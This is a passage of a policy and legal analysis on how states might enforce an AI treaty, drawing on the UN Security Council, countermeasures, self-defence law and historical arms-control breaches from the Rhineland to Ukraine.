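A state that wanted to address a rival's breach through formal channels would start with the treaty's own procedures, such as consultations and perhaps an inspection. If those failed, the treaty's governing body could refer the case to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea in 2003. The treaty banning biological weapons also lets any member complain to the Council directly. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

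Governments often stop well before this point. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) found that the IAEA had invoked its power to make special inspections only twice. Romania asked for the one in 1992, and North Korea refused the one in 1993. Revill and colleagues worry that disuse has made such inspections so sensitive that governments may no longer be able to use them.

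When its members agree, the Council can order sanctions under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, and it can authorize military action if sanctions are inadequate. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. All UN members must carry out its decisions. B could not object that its data centre is a domestic matter, because the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII.

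Breaking a treaty is not automatically a threat to the peace, however, and the Council has not worked out when an AI system would count as one. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists this among the main gaps in the Council's handling of AI. The Council has debated AI repeatedly, most recently in an informal session in September 2026, but has no regular source of technical advice. Its permanent members do not agree on creating a body to provide it.

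The veto is the larger obstacle. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but it has no such rule for decisions under Chapter VII. If B were a permanent member, it might have to abstain from a vote on urging it to negotiate, but it could veto any Council sanctions against itself.

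Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states. In May 2022, thirteen members of the Security Council voted to tighten sanctions on North Korea, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The General Assembly, which cannot impose sanctions, then held the debate now required after every veto. Koplow (2016), in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, considers the veto a serious enough defect that he looks for other ways to enforce nuclear disarmament.

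The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, is a weak alternative because it can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014, and none reached a ruling on disarmament. Even if A won a judgment and B ignored it, A's recourse under the UN Charter would again be the Security Council.

### Countermeasures

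A can also act without the Council by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would normally violate A's obligations to B but are lawful because B violated an obligation to A first. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) gives the example of a 1970s aviation dispute in which a tribunal accepted that the United States could restrict French flights after what it considered a French breach. A might similarly suspend a trade agreement with B.

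The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules on countermeasures in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and cannot involve force. It must aim to bring B back into compliance, so A must stop once B complies and cannot go on to impose the heavier punishment that Iklé thought deterrence required.

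Dunworth is not certain that countermeasures are lawful under every arms control treaty. The rules on countermeasures exclude some humanitarian obligations, and a ban on using chemical weapons might be one of them. She also expects countermeasures to be politically difficult without credible, independent confirmation of the breach. A would face that problem if its evidence came from a spy.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think most such operations would not count as a use of force, though some might be unlawful coercion. The United States could rarely justify them as countermeasures, because Chinese AI research usually violates no American right.

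An AI treaty would change this, because once B had promised to keep people watching its system, removing them would be a wrongful act against A. A could then argue that disabling the system temporarily, without lasting damage, was a lawful response. A would have this argument even if the treaty had no enforcement clause.

### Is a dangerous AI system an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. A state may consent to foreign military action on its territory, and the Security Council may authorize force. The other exception is self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

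Running a dangerous AI system at home is almost certainly not an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as even an imminent one. It might be an armed attack if B's system shut down A's hospitals and killed hundreds of people, because the ICJ judges an armed attack by its scale and effects, whatever the weapon. A would still have to show that B was responsible, and might also have to answer the objection that nobody in B's government intended the attack. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026) examines how intention and causation matter in such cases.

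Lawyers have argued for decades about how early a state may use force in self-defense. On the strict reading, an attack must have already begun. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* applies this reading to the American attack on Iran in 2026 and concludes that the attack was plainly illegal. The best argument for the strict reading is that if every government may decide for itself which future dangers justify war, Article 2(4) forbids very little, and B could use A's reasoning to bomb A's laboratories.

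Lawyers on the other side emphasize that Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent" right, which they take to include an older right to strike first when an attack is about to happen. Their usual precedent is the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that sees its enemy fuelling missiles might meet this test, but A does not, because it fears what B's system could help to build in two years' time.

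Some governments have stretched the idea of an imminent attack. George W. Bush's administration claimed a right to act against threats before they had fully formed. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, set out a more careful test, under which a state weighs how likely and how damaging an attack would be, and whether it would have another chance to stop it. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts the argument that followed. Jack Goldsmith, a former Bush administration lawyer, thought the two positions were nearly the same, while the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem insisted they were very different. Under Egan's test, A could argue that it would lose its last chance once B had copied the weights, but it would also need evidence that B was likely to attack someone.

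The MIRI draft's appeal to self-defence drops that requirement, because Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everybody even if nobody was planning an attack. If they are right, there might be no one left to respond afterwards. But governments cannot create a new exception to the UN Charter by signing another treaty, because the Charter prevails when the two conflict.

A would have a stronger case if it relied on B's consent, because B, by signing the draft, would have accepted in advance that others might attack its AI hardware. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such consent years ahead, and B would presumably withdraw it as soon as A's aircraft took off. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never signed it and so never consented.

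### Hughes's comparison

In 2022 Robert Hughes, a nuclear arms control specialist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, used three theories of compliance to compare responses to breaches of the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties. Managerialists think states mostly break treaties through confusion or lack of means, and should be given advice and help. Transformationalists expect a treaty to start with modest demands and change its members' attitudes over time. Hughes added a "punitivist" model, in which compliance depends on penalties. Six of his examples follow.

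| Case | Treaty | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons, 1970s to 1992 | Biological | Accused, pressed in private, later visited some sites |
| Cuban claim in 1997 that a US aircraft had spread crop pests | Biological | Held a formal consultation, which settled nothing |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, uncovered in 1991 | Nuclear | Reported it to the Security Council and forced Iraq to disarm |
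| South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments, revealed in 2004 | Nuclear | Expressed concern at the IAEA but did not involve the Council |
| American, Russian and Libyan delays in destroying chemical weapons | Chemical | Extended the deadlines and asked for more reports |
| Syria's use of chemical weapons | Chemical | Investigated and proposed sanctions, which Russia vetoed |

Hughes found that the response depended on the scale of the breach and on who committed it. Governments followed the steps in the treaty when the breach was large, but consulted and cooperated when it was small, whatever the treaty required. He concluded that the UN Security Council's permanent members and their allies are "fundamentally impervious to punitive measures".

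The second finding is plausible, but six chosen cases cannot establish how much each factor matters. South Korea ran small experiments and is an American ally, so either fact could explain the mild response. Iraq, the only one of the six to be punished heavily, had just lost a war against a large coalition. A study of known breaches also misses undetected cheating and cheating that fear of punishment prevented.

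Permanent members of the UN Security Council can still face some penalties. Western governments organized severe sanctions on Russia over its 2022 invasion of Ukraine without the Council, through an informal coalition described in Global Challenges' *Sanctions against Russia and the Role of the United Nations*. The sanctions were a response to a war, though, not to a broken weapons treaty.

The three treaties that Hughes studied also have many members, whereas the AI agreement between A and B is bilateral. Two of the most instructive disputes between Washington and Moscow, over a radar and a cruise missile, arose under treaties that were originally bilateral too.

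### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly enlarged its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to develop vaccines and medicines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation credible for much of the 1980s.

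Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, supplied much better evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately because they did not want a scandal that might weaken him and endanger other agreements. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

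Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit suspicious sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US government now says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

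The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, broke the treaty for about seventeen years without any formal penalty. Russia admitted the breach after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the violations may have continued.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites detected the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced across Soviet territory.

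The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar almost certainly violated the treaty. The Soviet government in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let American congressmen visit the unfinished site, and it halted construction soon afterwards.

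In 1988 the Reagan administration said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given it grounds to suspend the ABM Treaty. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar openly violated the treaty. Workers took it down over the next few years.

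This disproves the claim that major powers never reverse a breach, but not Hughes's claim about punishment, because Washington responded to the radar by withholding an agreement Gorbachev wanted, without using force or sanctions. The Soviet Union also needed the ABM Treaty to restrain Reagan's plans for missile defences in space, and the radar gave the Americans an excuse to abandon the treaty.

The breach was also unusually easy to end. The radar was too large for the Soviet Union to plausibly deny that it existed. It was not yet working, so the Soviet armed forces lost little existing capability by giving it up. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost more. Even so, the Soviet Union took more than six years after the radar's discovery to admit the breach.

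### Russia's INF missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Russia later began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty.

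Russia first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was below the treaty's limit. It also accused the United States of violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and a missile's range is hard to judge from a photograph.

The United States imposed only light penalties on Russia for violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December 2017, after Russia had begun deploying the banned 9M729 missile, the Commerce Department restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on it. The United States suspended its treaty obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. Russia kept the 9M729. In 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to deploy missiles of the kind the treaty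 had banned, and Ukraine's foreign minister said the same year that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country.

Dunworth counts withdrawal as a lawful form of enforcement. In this case it ended the American obligation but left the Russian breach in place. The withdrawal also suited Washington because China had never joined the treaty and had built large numbers of the missiles that the United States had given up.

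### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. Syria was an ally of Russia and had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though an older treaty banned it from using poison gas in war. Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Before Congress voted on the strikes, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously.

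About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left Syria by June 2014. American specialists destroyed the most dangerous ones on a ship in the Mediterranean, an improvised solution that Revill and colleagues describe as remarkable. No other case here removed so many weapons so quickly. This happened because an outside power had credibly threatened force and Syria's protector preferred disarmament to a bombing campaign.

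But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces attacked towns with chlorine from 2014 and hit Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017. The Council had warned in 2013 that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria cheated, but doing so required another vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Russia blocked a resolution on Khan Shaykhun in April, and in the autumn it vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate of the investigators who had found Syria responsible.

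Three permanent members of the Security Council acted without its authorization. On 7 April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said was used for the Khan Shaykhun attack, after warning Russian forces there. A year later, a chemical attack in Douma killed more than forty people. In response, the United States, Britain and France fired about 105 missiles at three sites linked to the weapons programme, avoiding Russian troops. None of the three had suffered an armed attack. Britain defended its part as humanitarian intervention, a justification many governments reject.

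The first strike on Syria did not stop the chemical attacks. Reports of chemical weapons use became much rarer after the second, but by then the government was winning the war and had less need of them. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Inspectors got broad access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

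### What A could learn from these cases

Hughes's conclusion is too strong for allies of the Security Council's permanent members. Russia protected Syria from Council sanctions, but the United States still struck Syria with missiles. The conclusion fits the cases involving the permanent members themselves well. The Soviet Union and Russia broke three treaties, and the heaviest direct penalty was an export restriction on two companies.

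The Krasnoyarsk radar is therefore A's best model, but the forbidden system in the provincial city is more like the 9M729, because it already works and B can dispute what it does. The radar is closer to a huge, half-built data centre that violated a treaty, which A could watch from space and B would not yet depend on. A would also need to withhold something B wanted more than the system, as Gorbachev wanted a nuclear treaty more than the radar. Advanced chips might work, if A had not already cut them off for other reasons.

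This kind of diplomacy is also slow. The Soviet radar was still unfinished after six years of argument, but B's system would be doing research from the first day.

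## When have outside states held back for fear of a wider war?

Fear of a wider war kept American troops out of Hungary in 1956 and NATO aircraft out of Ukraine in 2022, and it strongly influenced Washington during the North Korean crisis of 1994. The case most like A's is American planning against China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, where fear of a wider war was one of several reasons for holding back. Officials also doubted that an attack would have a lasting effect, and some doubted that a Chinese bomb was worth a war.

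A's reason for holding back matters to B. A better weapon could change A's mind if the only obstacle is that its bombers cannot do the job, but it will change much less if A fears a nuclear war.

| Case | What was at stake | Action considered | Fear of war | Other reasons for restraint | What outside states did instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland, 1936 | Two treaties that Germany broke | French military operation | Strong in Britain | Little support for the rule; no quick French force | Condemnation; military talks among allies |
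| Hungary, 1956 | Sympathy, but no alliance | Arms or troops | Strong | No route in; allies split over Suez | UN resolutions; help for refugees |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Sympathy, but no alliance | Nothing military in earnest | Taken for granted | Vietnam; hopes for arms talks | Cancelled summit; warning over Romania |
| China, 1963–64 | A feared weapon, but no broken treaty | Air raids, commandos, joint action with Moscow | Moderate | Short delay; poor intelligence; no Soviet help | Trade controls; promises to Asian allies |
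| China, 1969 | A border and a young nuclear arsenal | Soviet strike on nuclear sites | Probably strong | American disapproval; possibly a bluff | Troop build-up; border talks |
| North Korea, 1994 | Nuclear inspections | Strike on a reactor; sanctions | Strong | South Korean opposition; a deal within reach | Talks, fuel oil and promised reactors |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Security assurances, but no alliance | No-fly zone | Strong and public | Little use against missiles and artillery | Arms, intelligence and sanctions |

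### The Rhineland

On 7 March 1936 Adolf Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, a part of western Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to German forces. Germany had accepted the rule again in the Locarno treaty of 1925, which Britain and Italy promised to uphold. The breach was indisputable, and other states could detect it without inspectors.

The French cabinet discussed driving the Germans out, but General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief of staff, did not have a small force ready and said a serious operation would require mobilization. He also greatly overestimated the German force, partly by counting police and members of labour organizations as soldiers. Mobilization would have been expensive, and an election was seven weeks away.

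France wanted British support, but according to the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told him that Britain could not accept even one chance in a hundred of war. Many people in Britain also thought that Germany was entitled to station soldiers on its own territory, so they had little wish to enforce the rule against it. Italy was no help because it was under sanctions for invading Ethiopia.

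The League of Nations condemned Germany, and Britain agreed to military talks with France and Belgium. Germany then fortified the border and kept rearming, which made any later attempt to enforce the treaty much more dangerous. Powell thinks this kind of shift in power can make a state prefer war now to war later, yet France and Britain still waited.

### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

In late October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. On 4 November the Soviet army began to crush the revolt, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. The United States had no alliance with Hungary, but American politicians had talked for years about liberating eastern Europe, and broadcasts from the US-funded Radio Free Europe had encouraged the rebels.

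President Dwight Eisenhower sent neither troops nor arms to Hungary. On 26 October he asked his National Security Council whether Soviet leaders might start a world war if they thought they were losing eastern Europe. He later wrote that sending American troops in alone would have meant general war. His choice was easier because Hungary's only non-communist neighbour was Austria, which had just become neutral.

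The Suez crisis broke out in the same fortnight, and the quarrel over it made it hard for Western governments to act together over Hungary. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France joined in two days later, against Eisenhower's wishes. It was awkward to condemn the Soviet invasion of Hungary while two allies were invading Egypt. But Suez does not explain why the United States ruled out force. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had already said publicly on 27 October that Washington did not see the countries of eastern Europe as potential military allies, and American diplomats made sure that Moscow noticed.

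Suez may have mattered more in Moscow. On 30 October, Soviet leaders decided not to use more force in Hungary, but they reversed themselves the next day. Notes of their meeting record Nikita Khrushchev arguing that a retreat would encourage the West and add Hungary to its gains in Egypt. He may also have taken a promise of restraint, meant to prevent a world war, as a sign that an invasion was safe.

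The United States had even less choice when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Lyndon Johnson that the United States did not have the forces for military action. More than half a million American troops were in Vietnam, and the Czechoslovak government had ordered its own army not to resist. Johnson cancelled a planned summit on nuclear arms and later warned Moscow against invading Romania too. Because there was no plan that risked nuclear war, nobody had to weigh that danger very carefully. The case is therefore poor evidence about whether fear of a wider war holds states back, although it is good evidence that a government busy elsewhere will not take on a second crisis.

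### Options against China's bomb

One of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. China was breaking no promise by preparing one, because it refused to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 and no treaty yet banned acquiring nuclear weapons.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to show that US officials did much more than talk about attacking China's nuclear program, although McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, later dismissed the discussions as mere talk. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense a long list of ways to make China accept a test ban. It began with diplomacy and propaganda and went on to a naval blockade, sabotage by troops from Taiwan, a South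 Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids on nuclear sites and the use of a small nuclear weapon.

In the covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called open military force against China "unrealistic", although he was generally a hawk. He thought China might sign a treaty under attack and then ignore it. China would also probably retaliate, and the fighting could spread. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or quickly gave in.

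At the end of July the Pentagon asked for a plan to set back the Chinese programme with conventional bombs. The Joint Chiefs finished it in December, but the plan needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

Taiwan offered a way to attack China without American bombers. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president and the head of its security services, asked for American help with a commando raid. Kennedy wondered how planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-trained exiles in Cuba in 1961. The two governments agreed to study a raid together, but details of that study are still unavailable.

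### The approach to Moscow

China and the Soviet Union were nominally allies, but they had quarrelled, and Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, saw this as an opportunity. In a January 1963 letter, published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), he told Kennedy that the two superpowers could together compel China to stop its programme, if necessary by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities.

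Others around Kennedy liked the idea. At a White House meeting in June, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet help the Chinese could be "handled even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) takes this to mean a bombing.

Bundy had already raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, but Dobrynin would not discuss it. He complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO missile ships that would have given West Germany a part in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the plan in exchange for Soviet help, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

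In July Kennedy sent Harriman to Moscow to finish the test ban treaty and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". Burr and Richelson think he could hardly have said anything else. A Chinese delegation had just left Moscow after bitter talks, and he would have lost standing with communist parties everywhere if word had got out that he was plotting with Americans against another communist state.

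A would face a similar obstacle if it sought help from a third power friendly with B. Even a government that privately disliked B's system might refuse to join an attack on a partner, or might ask for a concession that A's allies would not accept.

### Robert Johnson's objections

By late 1963, US officials had made plans to attack China's nuclear sites, but no civilian had closely studied whether an attack was worthwhile. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined that question in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. An attack would therefore bring only a modest gain.

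Johnson also thought that a successful attack would disable the sites for only perhaps four or five years. China would keep its scientists, and the United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. American intelligence also could not be sure it had found every site. If China went on making bombs after a raid, the United States would have suffered the consequences of an attack and still faced a nuclear China.

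Each method had defects. Bombers sent from Taiwan would be recognised as American, because Taiwan had no real bombing force. A hundred commandos might overpower the guards at one site and damage it before the Chinese killed them, but hitting several sites would require simultaneous raids. A public threat would prompt China to strengthen its air defences.

Johnson worried that a conventional raid on China's nuclear sites could start a small war that might grow. China might attack Taiwan in return, and the United States would then have to counterattack or let down an ally. He did not expect a world war, because he thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack American forces over a raid limited to those sites. He also feared political damage, because much of the world would see a white power bombing a non-white country to keep it weak.

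He also asked whether arms control treaties could make an attack acceptable, the part of the study most relevant to A. He imagined agreements against spreading nuclear weapons and against producing the material for them. Even if most countries joined and agreed on economic sanctions, he saw a very wide "logical legal and political gap" between that and an American attack on China if it had stayed out. An agreement on sanctions would count against an attack, because governments would have settled on a milder penalty.

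A is in a better position than Washington was in 1964 because B did make a promise. But promising to keep people watching an AI system is very different from permitting another state to bomb a data centre. The MIRI draft's clause on Protective Actions would narrow this gap, though mainly for countries that had signed.

### The September decision and the test

On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's advisers Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open an attack if fighting broke out with China for another reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. The president approved the same day. Burr, in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, calls the decision provisional.

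According to McCone's record of the lunch, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, Rusk said a Chinese nuclear test was inevitable. He did not want a spy flight to find out the date because he could think of no political action he would take if he knew it.

Two days later a group of planners argued the question again. Henry Rowen of the Defense Department wanted a limited conventional air attack on the two main sites. He conceded that China would have few weapons for a long time, but he pointed out how much Soviet power had grown in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test. In another fifteen years, he said, China could have missiles able to reach America. He estimated that an attack would gain two to five years, no more than Robert Johnson had estimated, but he valued that time more than Johnson did.

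Robert Johnson replied that one attack would not be enough and that repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Walt Rostow, who ran the State Department's planning staff, thought nuclear weapons would make China more careful, as they had made the Soviet Union. He and Robert Komer, a White House official, also worried that if the United States bombed China's reactors, Egypt might feel free to bomb Israel's.

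Rowen's missile forecast was about right, since China tested an intercontinental missile at full range in 1980. But China did not become the reckless aggressor Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Officials in 1964 could not have known that, and their experts disagreed. The Pentagon office where Rowen worked warned that by 1980 a war with China could kill 100 million Americans, while State Department analysts expected China to stay cautious.

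According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible attack, but Burr and Richelson are not sure whether he supported an attack or only more study of one. Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin again on 25 September. The ambassador said that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower, and that ended the search for a partner.

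China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. In late August the CIA had predicted no test before 1965, because it assumed the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that American analysts considered unfinished, and the Baotou site actually made uranium products. Commandos sent only to Baotou would have attacked the wrong place. A could similarly destroy the data centre it knew about while B ran the system somewhere else.

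Historians have to infer which of the president's reasons mattered most, because the minutes of the September meetings do not rank them. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace, with the election seven weeks away. He also wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and Robert Johnson's work had made a Chinese bomb look tolerable. The president's approach to Moscow, which left joint action open, suggests that the danger and isolation of acting alone troubled him more than the prospect of delaying China's programme only briefly. Soviet consent would have made a wider war less likely and an attack easier to defend in public, but it would not have made the damage to the programme permanent. This evidence is not conclusive, because he may have expected Moscow to refuse.

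The United States responded to China's bomb by tightening controls on high-technology trade with China, keeping its spy planes and satellites over the nuclear sites, and promising to defend Asian countries that felt threatened. After the test, a committee under the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric considered an attack but instead recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan wanted military action, but the United States offered it reassurance instead.

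### Moscow considers a strike

Five years later the roles reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969 and again that summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials also sounded out European communist parties.

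Richard Nixon's administration made clear that it would not welcome an attack. In September Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of the peace. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was by then about to meet the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. Border talks began in October.

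The evidence on Soviet motives is thin. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko favoured a massive nuclear attack on China. In his account, another general, Nikolai Ogarkov, answered that a large attack would mean world war, while a few bombs would leave the Soviet Union in an endless fight against a huge population. If accurate, this is a clear case of restraint from fear of a wider war, but it is one man's recollection. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow ever meant to attack. Moscow may have made the soundings to frighten China into talks, and if so, it succeeded.

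China already had nuclear weapons by 1969, though few could reach Soviet cities. Robert Johnson had argued that an attack would become harder to justify and less certain to succeed once China had a stockpile. A would face the same problems once B had copied the weights.

### North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. North Korea had accepted these checks under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington could point to a broken obligation, which it had not been able to do with China.

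Defense Secretary William Perry had the military plan a strike on Yongbyon. The planners thought they could destroy the reactor without spreading radioactive material, though they could not be sure of destroying any plutonium that North Korea had already hidden. The strike never took place because it could have started a war. North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets near the border, many of them within range of Seoul. The military estimated that the first three months of a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, not counting civilians.

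Perry did not recommend the strike. He and President Bill Clinton prepared sanctions and reinforcements instead, even though North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June, while they were discussing how many extra troops to send, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say North Korea would freeze its programme and negotiate. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had firmly opposed a strike.

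Fear of war led Washington to avoid the most dangerous option, but Washington still took risks. Under the agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from an attack on China. The arrangement then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

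The artillery around Seoul also shows that B could deter A without nuclear weapons, by threatening an ally of A's within easy reach.

### Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked NATO to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft. Ukraine was not a NATO member. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none of them promised to fight for it.

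On 4 March, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, refused to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine because NATO pilots would have to shoot down Russian planes, which could lead to a full-fledged war in Europe. A week later President Joe Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Vladimir Putin had meanwhile warned that Russia would treat any country that imposed a no-fly zone as a participant in the war. No other Western leaders in these cases described their fear so openly while they were still deciding.

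Fighter patrols also raised practical doubts. Missiles and artillery were doing much of the damage, and patrols would not have stopped the shells. To fly safely, NATO might have had to bomb air defences inside Russia. These doubts made it easier to refuse, but they were hardly the main reason, since Ukraine's government badly wanted whatever help it could get.

Western governments sent Ukraine anti-tank and anti-aircraft weapons, shared intelligence and froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. They also grew bolder over time. In March 2022 the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to send Ukraine old fighter jets through an American base because Russia might see it as an escalation, but by 2024 Ukraine was flying American-designed F-16s. The limit that outside states seem to have kept most firmly was that their own forces would not kill Russians. An attack on B's data centre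 would break that limit immediately, while supplying arms or imposing sanctions would not.

### Why Cuba was different

Governments sometimes accept a serious risk of war to remove a threat. In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and prepared to invade. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

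The United States confronted the Soviet Union over Cuba partly because missiles so close to the American coast raised the stakes. But McNamara told his colleagues that they made little difference to the military balance, since Soviet missiles could already reach the United States from home. Kennedy had also publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba, whereas Washington never gave such a warning about China's first nuclear test. Backing down would have cast doubt on his promises elsewhere, above all in Berlin, and might have lost his party votes in the November elections. The believable threats discussed earlier depend on this kind of commitment.

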